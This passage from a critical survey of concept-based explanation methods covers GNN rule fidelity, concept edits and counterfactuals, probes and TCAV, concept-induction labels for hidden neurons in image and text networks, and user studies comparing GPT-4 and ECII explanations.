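A fidelity score may also be calculated for a different explanation from the one shown to the user. Some methods for graph neural networks group parts of graphs into internal concepts, learn a logical rule over these concepts and calculate the rule's fidelity. The user, however, sees one sample subgraph for each concept, which may represent the concept badly. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the displayed rule to the input graphs. It counts a prediction as wrong if no class's rules apply, or if the rules for several classes do.

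On BBBP, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain, an earlier method called GraphTrail scored 50% in every run, and none of its subgraphs was a valid piece of a molecule. GraphTrail gives rules for only one of the two classes and assigns everything else to the other. Since invalid subgraphs match no molecules, it puts every molecule in the same class. It is then right about all the molecules in one class and wrong about all those in the other, which averages to 50%.

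Geng and colleagues open with a different dataset, Mutagenicity, where they say that GraphTrail has a fidelity of 66% although none of its subgraphs is chemically valid. But their results table lists about 62% of those subgraphs as valid, so BBBP is the clearer example.

*LogicXGNN* builds its rules from the network's internal activity. For each node, it records the shape of the neighbourhood the network drew information from and whether certain activations exceeded a threshold. One decision tree combines these records into rules that reproduce the network's predictions, and others translate the records into properties of atoms or other nodes. By the stricter measure, the rules agreed with the network on 85.3% of BBBP and 81.4% of Mutagenicity.

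Geng and colleagues also test the method on artificial graphs that belong to class 1 if they contain at least two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. With deep enough decision trees, the method recovered in full the rule that generated the labels. But this is evidence about the network only if the network learned the same rule. If it learned a shortcut instead, the correct explanation would be different.

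Concept induction has the same gap wherever a class name means one thing in the ontology and another to the reader, as with ∃contains.SelfConnectedObject.

### Editing the concepts

Testing whether a classifier uses a concept requires changing the input. Counterfactual explanations describe such a change, and some researchers use a knowledge graph to choose it. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest set of edits to an input's concepts that would make the classifier put it in class X instead of class Y.

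The knowledge graph determines the size of each edit. Replacing a dog with a wolf is a small edit because the two are close together in the hierarchy, and replacing it with a truck is a larger one. The method looks for the smallest total edit that turns the description of one photograph into the description of another that the classifier puts in the desired class. Adding up the edits over many photographs gives what Filandrianos and colleagues call a "global" counterfactual. They report preliminary experiments on CLEVR-Hans3, the biased images of solids, and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

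In the wolf example, suppose the descriptions list only the animal and any snow. For each of the 50 photographs that the classifier calls "dog", the smallest edit that changes the output to "wolf" is to add snow. If nobody annotated the snow, a dog on bare ground and a dog in snow have the same description but different outputs, so the smallest list of edits is empty. An empty list is a clear warning that the vocabulary lacks something the classifier may be using. The concept learner's score of 0.90 on the same data is a much weaker warning.

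An edit has to be small in terms of concepts, because a change that is small in pixels can be invisible. Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Choose your Data Wisely* that a minimal pixel edit may be an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to a person but gets a different output. "Add snow" changes the pixels more, but a person can understand it. *Structure Your Data* (2024) also includes the relations between objects in the descriptions, so moving a person from beside a bicycle onto it can count as an edit. It recommends that domain experts help choose the annotations, since the edits can only use what the annotations contain.

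Comparing the descriptions of two existing photographs does not test whether the classifier uses a concept, because the photographs also differ in light, background and other unannotated details, any of which could have changed the output. Testing this requires editing one photograph and running the classifier on the result. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) makes such edits step by step with a pre-trained diffusion model, a program that can alter an image on request, and needs no access to the classifier's internals. Its experiments show a gap between human reasoning and the behaviour of neural networks, so an edit that would change a person's answer may not change the network's. However, a diffusion model can also make changes that were not requested. If it brightens the sky when it adds snow, a change in the classifier's output can't be attributed to the snow alone.

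Some counterfactuals do not involve the classifier. *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) changes the facts in a knowledge base until an individual enters or leaves a given concept. For example, deleting the snow from a photograph's record removes the photograph from ∃contains.Snow. The deletion explains why the expression applied, but the classifier's output stays the same because the pixels have not changed.

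### Calculating the effect of a concept

Bjøru and colleagues measure the effect of an edit with the probability of sufficiency, a quantity from the theory of causation. For a concept v and an output w, each either 0 or 1, it is

P(w would be 1 if someone set v to 1 | v = 0 and w = 0).

None of the 50 photographs that the classifier calls "dog" contains snow, and adding snow would change all 50 answers to "wolf", so the probability of sufficiency of snow is 1. For the presence of a wolf, the probability is calculated over the 45 of these photographs that show dogs. Replacing the dog with a wolf without changing the ground would change none of the answers, so the probability is 0, even though ∃contains.Wolf had a coverage accuracy of 0.90.

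The result for the animal assumes that the ground stays the same when the animal changes. The framework includes a causal model of the concepts, and one could argue that wolves bring snow into photographs because photographers have to go to cold places to find them. In that model, changing the animal also changes the ground. If 90% of wolf photographs and 10% of dog photographs have snow for this reason alone, the probability of sufficiency of "wolf" is between 0.89 and 1, and the data cannot narrow that range. Bjøru and colleagues consider such intervals for cases in which people know only part of the causal model. They stress that readers have to interpret an explanation under the same assumptions used to produce it. Their own examples come from a proof of concept with classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

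### Reading concepts from the activations

A researcher can also look for the concept inside the network instead of changing the input. In 2021, Manuel de Sousa Ribeiro and João Leite proposed training small classifiers to detect an ontology's concepts from a network's activations, the numbers that its units compute for an input. A reasoner can then combine the concepts found for one input with the general statements in the ontology to derive a justification for the output. The facts about the input come from the network's activations, whereas concept induction takes them from a list that somebody made by looking at the photograph.

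Such small classifiers are called probes, and training one for a chosen concept still requires inputs labelled with that concept. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a photograph shows a wolf, the activations contain that information, but the network's output may still depend on the snow in the photograph instead.

The probe can also detect the wrong concept. If it is trained on the hundred photographs of wolves and dogs, it can reach 90% accuracy for "wolf" by detecting snow, the same shortcut the classifier uses. Training it on photographs in which wolves and snow occur independently would prevent this.

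TCAV, a widely used method that Bjøru and colleagues describe, also tests whether the network uses a concept. It treats a linear probe as a direction in activation space. For each image, it calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class, and it reports the share of images for which it would. A high share for snow and a low one for wolf would suggest that the network is using snow as a shortcut. But if the wolf probe has learned to detect snow, both shares will be high, and someone who checks only "wolf" will be wrongly reassured.

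### Is it only a correlation?

Himmelhuber and colleagues object that the 2017 method, like others that only match inputs with outputs, cannot identify which information influenced a prediction. The objection is correct for an expression that nobody has tested further. The learner never runs the classifier on a changed input, so it can find only a correlation between the classifier's outputs and the recorded facts. High fidelity means that the correlation also holds for new inputs of the same kind.

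The usual reply is to treat the expression as a hypothesis to test. ∃contains.BodyOfWater, the expression from the mountain test, is little evidence about a network by itself, but it can be tested by showing the network mountains without water and water without mountains. Expressions suit this purpose because a person can work out which new photographs to use more easily from "contains a body of water" than from a highlighted patch of pixels. Sarker and colleagues don't claim more than this, and say that their paper only attempts to explain input-output behaviour.

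The reply is weaker when the vocabulary is poor. A learner cannot propose snow as a hypothesis if the graph does not record snow, and testing the wrong hypotheses may not lead to the right one. There can also be many hypotheses to test. Roads, windows and buildings always occurred together in the warehouse photographs, so separating them would take new photographs with each one alone and with each pair.

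A test can also mislead when any one of several features is enough for the network's answer. Suppose a network answers "outdoor warehouse" if it detects a road or a building. Painting out the road in a photograph that has both leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network ignores roads. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) distinguishes necessary explanations, whose removal changes the prediction, from sufficient ones, which guarantee the prediction whatever the rest of the input. In this photograph the road is sufficient but not necessary. Removing features can only reveal which ones are necessary, so the researcher also has to add a road to a photograph that has neither a road nor a building.

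## Can the method say what a hidden neuron responds to?

A network has layers of hidden neurons between its input and its output, and each neuron computes an activation for every input. Concept induction can also be used on a single neuron, by choosing the examples differently. Images that activate the neuron strongly become the positive examples, and images that activate it weakly or not at all become the negative ones. The search works as before, but the resulting expression is a proposed label for the neuron, such as "crosswalk", rather than an explanation of an answer such as "street".

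A group at Kansas State University has done most of this work. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, which merges several conference papers. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) and a 2024 conference paper describe earlier stages of the same study, so they do not independently confirm it. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler call the earlier result a single example.

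### Proposing the labels

Dalal and colleagues trained the image network ResNet50V2 to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene, including bathroom, bedroom, kitchen, highway, skyscraper and street. The network classified 86% of the validation images correctly. The researchers studied a late layer of 64 neurons because later layers tend to respond to objects, which are easier to match with classes in the Wikipedia hierarchy than the lines, colours and textures that early layers tend to respond to.

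Dalal and colleagues ran 1,370 photographs through the network and noted each neuron's highest activation. Photographs that reached at least 80% of that maximum formed P, and those at or below 20% formed N. If a neuron's highest activation is 5, for example, P contains the photographs at 4 or above and N those at 1 or below. A photograph at 3 is in neither set, so the label is based only on the extremes. A single unusually strong activation raises both thresholds and can leave very few photographs in P. Dalal and colleagues describe the thresholds as their best guess.

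ECII then searched for expressions over the annotated objects, and the expression with the highest coverage accuracy became the neuron's label. Fourteen neurons never activated, and the other 50 each received a label. Some labels name two classes, such as "footboard, chain". In the paper's notation, this label is Footboard ⊓ Chain, which strictly means a single thing that is both a footboard and a chain. It is presumably meant to describe a photograph that contains both.

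All 50 labels had a coverage accuracy of at least 0.96, but a high score is easy to reach. Few photographs activate a neuron close to its maximum, so the positive set P is much smaller than the negative set N, and even an expression that covers no photographs would score close to 1. With so many object names to choose from, some rare object may also appear in several positives by coincidence.

### Testing the labels on new images

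To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it and ran the resulting images through the network. They used 80% of these target images to confirm the label and kept the rest for a statistical test. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the target images in the first set activated the neuron. For neuron 1, labelled "crosswalk", 165 of 186 images activated it. The neuron also activated for 28.9% of the images from searches for the other labels.

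Only 20 of the 50 labels passed, and coverage accuracy was a poor guide to which ones would:

| Neuron | Label | Coverage accuracy | Target images that activate it | Non-target images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 20 | fire hydrant | 0.990 | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| 60 | paper towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

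The label for neuron 60 fitted the original photographs almost perfectly, yet none of the 87 new images activated the neuron. Some labels may have failed because of the new images rather than the neuron. For example, most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, unlike the images in ADE20K.

The confirmation rule uses only target images, so "central reservation" passed even though neuron 43 also activated for 85% of the other images. The rule also seems to count very weak activations. Dalal and colleagues say that an image activates a neuron if its activation exceeds 80% of the maximum. But elsewhere they report the same 85% as the share of images with any activation above zero, and only 2.9% of the non-target images exceeded 60% of the maximum. So the labels were learned from strong activations but apparently confirmed with activations of any strength.

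The statistical test, a Mann–Whitney U test, does take non-target images into account. It ranks all the images by activation and checks whether the target images rank higher than chance would explain. It does not assume that activations are normally distributed, so it suits neurons whose activation is often exactly zero. On the images set aside for the test, 19 of the 20 confirmed labels passed at p < 0.05, and "building" failed.

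A label can pass this test even if the difference is small. For neuron 18, labelled "slope", the median activation was 1.44 for target images and 1.00 for the others, with a p-value of 0.02. For crosswalks, the medians were 4.13 and 0.

### Three ways of labelling the same neurons

Dalal and colleagues also labelled the neurons with two other methods. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to choose a word for each neuron from the 20,000 most common English words. It needs no object annotations. For the other method, they gave the language model GPT-4 lists of the objects in the positive photographs and in a small selection of negative ones, and asked it what distinguished the two groups.

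| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Also passed the statistical test | Distinct labels after removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

The 25 for GPT-4 should probably be 26, because one of the two labels that failed has a reported z-score of −2.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the printed 0.164.

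Concept induction produced the most distinct labels, but GPT-4 found passing labels for more neurons. Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performed best. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "Bedroom", "Kitchen" and "Bathroom", repeat the classes the network was trained to output. These labels may be correct, but they reveal little about how the network recognises a bedroom. "Night table" would be more informative if it were the right label.

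It is hard to tell whether the method can identify what a hidden neuron responds to. For four neurons, each of the three methods produced a label that passed both tests. The percentages below are the shares of target and non-target images that activated each neuron.

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | night table (90% / 57%) | dresser (95% / 66%) | Bedroom (98% / 63%) |
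| 18 | slope (92% / 70%) | dining (93% / 74%) | Outdoor Scenery (92% / 74%) |
| 43 | central reservation (96% / 85%) | highways (100% / 62%) | Outdoor Urban Scene (91% / 58%) |
| 49 | footboard, chain (89% / 67%) | bedroom (96% / 56%) | Bedroom (96% / 36%) |

The labels for neuron 3 are consistent, since night tables and dressers are both bedroom furniture. But an image search for "night table" mostly returns pictures of bedrooms, and most of the non-target images show other kinds of scene. A neuron that responds to bedrooms in general would therefore pass the test for "night table". Testing the neuron on images of bedrooms without a night table, and of night tables in a shop or workshop, would help show whether it responds to night tables or to bedrooms.

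The labels "slope", "dining" and "outdoor scenery" all passed for neuron 18, though they have little in common. The neuron activates for most images of any kind, so the 80% rule is easy to satisfy, and the statistical test needs only a moderate difference in ranks. Passing both tests shows that a label is associated with the neuron's activation, but other labels may fit just as well or better.

### Concepts spread over several neurons

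A concept may also be detectable from the whole layer when no single neuron tracks it well. Dalal and colleagues tested this by training a probe for each candidate concept, confirmed or not, on all 64 activations. On unseen images, the linear version of these probes averaged 91.5% accuracy for the 69 concepts from concept induction, 91.6% for the 22 from CLIP-Dissect and 87.6% for the 21 from GPT-4.

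They add that the best 22 concepts from concept induction averaged 96.0%. Comparing these with all 22 from CLIP-Dissect is unfair, because choosing the best third of a list raises its average. More usefully, the probes recognised 68 of the 69 concepts with at least 80% accuracy, although most of the single-neuron labels had failed. Information about many of these concepts seems to be spread over several neurons.

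Requiring several neurons to be active at once can therefore make a label more reliable. Four neurons in this layer are associated with skyscrapers:

| Neurons that must all be active | Images of skyscrapers | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Each neuron added to a group excludes many images of other things but also some of skyscrapers. With 64 neurons there are 2⁶⁴ possible groups, far too many to test, so Dalal and colleagues considered only groups of neurons with related labels.

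### How far an activation can be trusted

Dalal and colleagues also use the share of non-target images that activate a neuron as an "error margin". For example, 12.4% of images without a buffet activate neuron 62 above 20% of its maximum. They infer that a new image that activates the neuron above this level contains a buffet, and that this inference is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

This inference confuses two probabilities. The 12.4% is the chance that the neuron activates when an image shows no buffet, whereas a user wants the chance that an image shows no buffet when the neuron activates. The second depends on how common buffets are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet and the neuron activates for all ten. It will also activate for about 123 of the other 990 images, so about 92% of its activations will be for images without a buffet. The error margins still help to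 compare neurons, but they do not show how likely a detection is to be correct.

A stricter activation threshold lowers the error margin. For "central reservation", the margin falls from 85.0% for any activation to 19.7% for activations above 40% of the maximum and 2.9% for those above 60%. But the paper gives the share of target images only for activations above zero, so it is unclear how many images of central reservations the stricter thresholds would miss.

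Dalal and colleagues checked the margins on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, for which paid workers had filled in missing annotations, and found many of them much lower. For "road", detected by neurons 48 and 51 together, the share of non-target images fell from 44.6% to 8.5%. One likely reason is that a Google image found by searching for another label, such as "crosswalk", often shows a road too but counts as a non-target image for "road".

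The margins for strong activations were less consistent between the two image collections. Above 40% of the maximum, the margin for "crosswalk" rose from 1.5% on the Google images to 9.8% on ADE20K. Above 60%, the strictest level, 23 concepts had a statistically significant difference between the collections, and 11 of them had a higher margin on ADE20K. Dalal and colleagues describe the margins as reliable and generalizable, but their combined test at this level gave a p-value of 0.058, which does not support that claim.

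### A second image dataset

Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the procedure on SUN2012 with a different network, InceptionV3. The network sorted photographs into ten scene types, nine of them also used in the ADE20K study, with a validation accuracy of 92.7%. They again labelled 64 neurons and tested each label on up to 100 images from Google. They confirmed 32 labels, of which 29 passed the Mann–Whitney test.

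They compare their 32 neurons with 19 for ADE20K, but the 19 had also passed the statistical test. On the same criteria, the counts are 32 against 20 for confirmed labels, and 29 against 19 for confirmed labels that also passed the statistical test. The second network still has more labelled neurons, but the reason is unclear because the dataset, the network and the number of test images all changed.

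Some of the additional labels are repeated. Six neurons have the label "snowy mountain" and two have "skyscraper", and both labels are among the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise. In total, 23 distinct labels passed both tests, compared with 18 for ADE20K.

"Crosswalk" is one of the clearest labels in both studies. In SUN2012, 81% of the crosswalk images used for confirmation activated the neuron, against 23% of the others. "Fence" is much less clear, with 99% against 78%. The SUN2012 study shows that the procedure works on a second dataset, but the same group ran it with the same tests, so it has the same weaknesses, including non-target images that come mostly from other kinds of scene.

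### Neurons in a text classifier

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, applied the same thresholds to a network that sorts news items into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each neuron, they used a program that picked out words prominent in the positive texts but not in the negative ones and matched each word to its most common noun meaning in WordNet, instead of using a class expression learner. The study therefore tests the choice of examples and the confirmation procedure, but not concept induction itself.

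Of the 64 neurons, 53 had a label that could be tested. GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences containing each neuron's concepts and 20 without them. Das and colleagues used half of these sentences in each of two rounds of testing. In the first round, 31 labels passed. Of these, 25 also passed the second round, 23 of them with p < 0.05.

The statistics are hard to accept as published. Twenty of the 25 neurons have the same z-score, −3.7796. With ten sentences containing the concept and ten without it, this value means every sentence with the concept activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence without it. For neuron 13, however, 80% of the sentences with the concept and 30% of those without it exceeded the activation threshold. Some sentences without the concept must therefore have activated the neuron more strongly than some with it, so the two results cannot both be right for the same sentences.

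The labels also stay close to the four topics. Seven of the 25 neurons are labelled with Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip, and several others with software and code. A neuron that responds to world news in general would probably pass the test for "Iraq". Das and colleagues conclude that these concepts activate neurons, which influence the output, but they did not measure any neuron's effect on it.

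### Textures instead of objects

All these labels name objects, places or topics, which suits the late layers of a network. Studying agricultural images, Dalal and colleagues instead built the knowledge graph from measurements of the image. They wanted to know what networks respond to in patches of background. An earlier study had found that networks trained on plant images could often classify 20-by-20-pixel patches better than chance, even though most patches showed little or none of the plant.

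A program computed 338 numbers for each patch, grouped into 13 families that describe properties such as edges, texture and brightness. Dalal and colleagues divided the range of each number into intervals and made each interval a class. For example, a patch with a value of 0.1225 on one Gabor filter, which measures stripe-like texture, links to an individual in the class for values from 0.105 to 0.150. That class is a subclass of a broader one for the whole filter. A neuron can then have a label such as "has a value between 0.105 and 0.150 on this Gabor filter". These labels don't require anyone to annotate objects, but they are hard to picture.

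The study covered five datasets, five patch positions, four networks and three depths in each network. For each layer, Dalal and colleagues selected 50 neurons with highly variable activations that correlated with the network's confidence. They used 70% of the patches for learning and kept 30% for testing. Positive examples activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative examples activated it to more than zero but at most 20%. They gave CELOE, the DL-Learner algorithm that favours short expressions, 60 seconds for each combination of neuron and descriptor family.

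To validate an expression, they compared the held-out patches that satisfied it with those that did not. It had to pass a Mann–Whitney test at p < 0.05 and reach a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta measures the size of the difference:

δ = P(a patch that satisfies the expression has the higher activation) − P(it has the lower one),

for one patch drawn at random from each group. Without ties, a delta of 0.33 means that the patch that satisfies the expression has the higher activation in about two thirds of such pairs. This requirement excludes differences that are significant but small, like the one for "slope".

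| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Combinations of neuron and descriptor family | 105,000 |
| CELOE returned an expression | 77,027 |
| Tested on held-out patches | 48,013 |
| Validated | 13,164 |

The validated cases are 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of those attempted. One family, the Zernike moments, which describe shape, produced no usable label. CELOE returned "Thing", the class that contains everything, in all 7,759 runs that gave a result.

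Chance alone cannot explain the validated cases. If no expression were related to its neuron, about 2,400 of the 48,013 tests would still give p < 0.05. Across all datasets and patch positions, 22,332 tests did. Even if 2,400 of these were due to chance and all had a large enough delta, they would make up only 18% of the validated cases.

The delta requirement adds little protection when one group is small, and Dalal and colleagues accepted groups of only three patches. With three patches in one group and many in the other, a result needs a delta of about 0.55 to be significant, so the 0.33 requirement excludes no significant results. This may explain why 1,641 of the 1,642 significant results for WeedCrop, one of the five datasets, were validated. For Cassava, the requirement removed almost two thirds of the significant results.

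The held-out patches were also not completely separate from the learning stage, because the intervals ran from the lowest to the highest value among all patches, including the held-out ones. This probably had little effect on the results, since it did not involve the neurons' activations. But it means the labels have not been tested on patches outside that range.

### Which layers and which textures?

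The average validation rate fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in the later ones and 12.0% in the deepest. Edge and Gabor descriptors had the highest rates of all, but Dalal and colleagues tested them only in middle layers. They had asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families were worth testing at which depth. The high average in the middle layers could therefore come partly from the descriptors tested there, and the high rates of these descriptors partly from the layers. A breakdown by family helps to separate the two:

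| Descriptor family | Middle | Later | Deepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge statistics | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gabor filters | 60.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura texture | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Combined first four moments | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.4% |

The three families tested at all depths also become less successful in deeper layers, so the choice of descriptors cannot explain the whole decline. But edge and Gabor descriptors lead by less when only middle layers are compared. Across all depths, the Chebyshev–Fourier descriptors have a success rate of 30.4%, less than half that of edges, but in middle layers the two are ten percentage points apart.

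Neurons in the deepest layers may respond to objects or parts of objects, which measurements of texture describe poorly, so a low rate there does not mean that these neurons are harder to interpret in general. The ADE20K study used object names on the late layer for this reason.

The validation rate also showed no relationship to how well the networks classified background patches. It was lowest for Cassava (19.2%), where background classification was far above chance, and highest for Sugarcane (40.5%), where it was only moderately above chance. Five datasets are too few to rule out a relationship. Dalal and colleagues say that their results do not establish which features influence the classification.

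### From a neuron's label to a decision

Explaining a decision requires the hidden neurons' weights as well as their labels. In a network like the one in the ADE20K study, the score for each output class is typically a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so a neuron's contribution to "street" is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. Suppose the crosswalk neuron has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and the road neuron has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.1. The crosswalk neuron contributes 2.0 and the road neuron only 0.6, although the road neuron is more active.

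Dalal and colleagues built an online tool, ConceptLens, that lists the concepts detected in an uploaded picture and their error margins. A user can see what the labelled neurons responded to, but not which of them led the network to its answer. Setting a neuron's activation to zero and recomputing the output would show whether the answer depends on that neuron.

Labels for individual neurons, combined with the neurons' weights, could reveal things that an expression for the whole class might miss. In the example of wolves and snow, a neuron labelled "snow" with a large weight for "wolf" would point directly to the shortcut. The labels could list each influence on the answer "wolf" separately, while an expression learned from the outputs combines them all.

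This works only if each neuron has one meaning. Dalal and colleagues mention earlier research that found neurons responding to several unrelated concepts. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to both fire hydrants and teapots. Its positive examples will mix street and kitchen photographs, and the most accurate label would be "a fire hydrant or a teapot". If the learner returns only "fire hydrant", perhaps because the sample contains more hydrants, the label can still pass the tests, since images of hydrants activate the neuron. But the label will be the wrong explanation whenever the neuron contributes to the answer "kitchen". Neuron 18 in the ADE20K study may be an example. If it contributes to the answer "dining room", then "slope" is a misleading explanation and "dining" a plausible one, even though both labels passed the same tests.

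## Do people understand the expressions, and do language models write better ones?

Coverage accuracy, fidelity and the neuron tests compare an explanation with data or a network, without involving readers. Most studies with readers have asked them which of several explanations they prefer. One asked people to predict a system's behaviour from an explanation, which is a harder test.

### Choosing between lists of concepts

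In their first study, Widmer and colleagues used 45 pairs of image sets from ADE20K. Each pair contrasted two scenes, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight randomly chosen photographs of each. Participants compared explanations produced by people, by ECII with the Wikipedia hierarchy, and by a partly random procedure. For the human explanations, three raters looked at the photographs without labels. The list of seven concepts began with those all three had named, followed by those two had named, and any remaining places were filled at random from the rest. ECII's list was its seven highest-rated concepts.

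The 296 participants in the analysis found ECII's lists more meaningful than the partly random ones, but chose the human list over ECII's 87% of the time. Widmer and colleagues conclude that concept induction can explain differences between groups of data in a way people find meaningful. However, a partly random list is a weak baseline, and the study grouped the photographs by scene rather than by a classifier's output.

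In their other study, which did involve a classifier, 100 participants matched explanations to sets of photographs that the classifier had got right or wrong. The score was d′, which measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart and is zero for guessing. It is unclear which cases they had to tell apart, because the paper's design and results differ. The design compares true positives (photographs of a scene that the classifier recognised) with false negatives (photographs of the same scene that it missed), but the results compare true positives with true negatives (photographs of other scenes that it correctly rejected). Only the comparison with false negatives tests whether an explanation helps people see where the classifier goes wrong, because people can tell a kitchen from a street without any insight into the classifier.

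### GPT-4 against ECII

*Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) reused the 45 pairs and replaced the partly random lists with lists from GPT-4. GPT-4 received the names of the objects in both sets, but not the photographs, and was instructed to give seven concepts that distinguish set A from set B.

Barua and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 35 who failed more than one of five attention checks. The other 265 each judged 15 image pairs, making three comparisons per pair. The last column below shows the number of image pairs on which most participants preferred the first source.

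| Comparison | Choices | Share for the first source | Image pairs won, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% | 44 |
| Human or GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% | 36 (1 tie) |
| GPT-4 or ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% | 31 (2 ties) |

They also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source i an ability θᵢ such that people prefer i to j with probability

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

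With ECII fixed at 0, the average ability was 1.77 for the human lists and 0.72 for GPT-4's, and all three sources differed significantly.

The averages combine very different results for different image pairs. For bakeries against apartment buildings, GPT-4's list beat ECII's by 72 choices to 12, and it also beat the human list. For beauty salons against forest paths, GPT-4's list lost to ECII's by 66 to 22. GPT-4's list for the salons included "Public Transport", perhaps because the object names it was given included "tramcar" and "trolley car". ECII's list included items such as a hair dryer, a mirror and a sink.

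The bakery lists suggest what the participants were rewarding:

| Source | Concepts for the bakeries |
|---|---|
| Human | bake, bakery, bread, indoor, product, store, woman |
| GPT-4 | bakery shop, pastry display, bread shelf, indoor scene, cake counter, bread basket, food showcase |
| ECII | basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall |

ECII's concepts answer the question because a bakery photographed from inside has a ceiling and a floor, while an apartment building photographed from the street usually shows neither. But they describe the photographs less well, because a reader has to infer that the photographs show a bakery, which is explicit in the other two lists. If a classifier had answered "bakery", however, the explanation "bakery shop" would only repeat the answer. "Bread" and "ceiling" would be more useful explanations because someone could remove those things from a photograph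 to see whether the answer changes.

The two studies also didn't test whether people can read a class expression such as ∃contains.(DurableGood ⊓ ¬ForestProduct), because participants saw ECII's output only as a list of words, without ∃, ⊓ or ¬.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and current models can look at the photographs themselves, so the 63% is a poor guide to what language models can do today. Lists that are better for readers may still be worse for other purposes. Barua suggests in *Concept Induction Using LLMs*, a doctoral paper from the same year, that the concepts people like may not describe a neuron well.

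### Why prediction is the harder test

Asking people which explanation they prefer does not test whether they understand the classifier. Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" for any image that contains snow. Someone may still choose "contains a wolf" over "contains snow" as the reason because it sounds more sensible, and their choice would not be marked wrong. Their mistake would show if they had to predict the classifier's answer for a dog in snow, because they would not expect "wolf".

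Ratings have the same weakness. The survey in *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* gave participants short stories about AI systems that classified animals or members of a family, and asked them to rate counterfactual explanations. For each animal story, participants saw all two to five candidate explanations in random order. The systems existed only in the stories, so participants could not check the explanations against actual behaviour.

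Zhang and colleagues used a prediction test for what they call explainable benchmarking. Benchmarks usually reduce a system's performance to a few numbers, and they wanted to describe which tasks a system can do. They studied four systems that answer ordinary-language questions from a knowledge graph. They represented each benchmark question as an individual, with facts about its wording, its correct answers and the database query that retrieves them. The questions a system answers with an F1-score of at least 0.5 are its positive examples, and the rest are its negative examples.

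### PruneCEL

The resulting knowledge bases contain between 73 and 156 million statements. At this size, CELOE and DRILL could not even generate the refinements of ⊤ within the ten-minute limit, and EvoLearner and NCES returned nothing.

Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a new learner, PruneCEL, which avoids generating expressions that cover none of the examples. To refine ∃hasIriAnswer.⊤, "has an answer that is an entity", it first builds the template ∃hasIriAnswer.μ, where μ marks a gap. It then queries the database for classes that can fill the gap so that at least one example satisfies the result. If some questions have places as answers and none has a person, the database returns Place but not Person. The same query counts the positive and negative examples for each class, so PruneCEL doesn't need a separate query for each candidate.

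This pruning makes the refinement operator incomplete because it can no longer reach expressions that no example satisfies, but these would be useless for describing the given questions. PruneCEL scores the remaining expressions by a measure such as accuracy or F1 and subtracts 0.01 for each symbol.

The tested version can also split a problem. When it finds an expression that covers at least two positive examples and no negative ones, it sets those positives aside, searches briefly for an expression that covers the remaining positives, and combines the two expressions. The table's scores for ⊤ follow from the numbers of questions answered correctly and incorrectly.

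| Benchmark | System | Right / wrong | F1 of ⊤ | F1 of PruneCEL | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9-plus (DBpedia) | gAnswer | 18 / 115 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 19 |
| QALD-9-plus (DBpedia) | MST5 | 28 / 105 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 24 |
| QALD-9-plus (DBpedia) | TeBaQA | 22 / 111 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 23 |
| QALD-9-plus (Wikidata) | DeepPavlov | 26 / 90 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 107 |
| QALD-9-plus (Wikidata) | MST5 | 35 / 81 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 28 |
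| QALD-10 | DeepPavlov | 61 / 333 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 10 |
| QALD-10 | MST5 | 121 / 273 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 20 |

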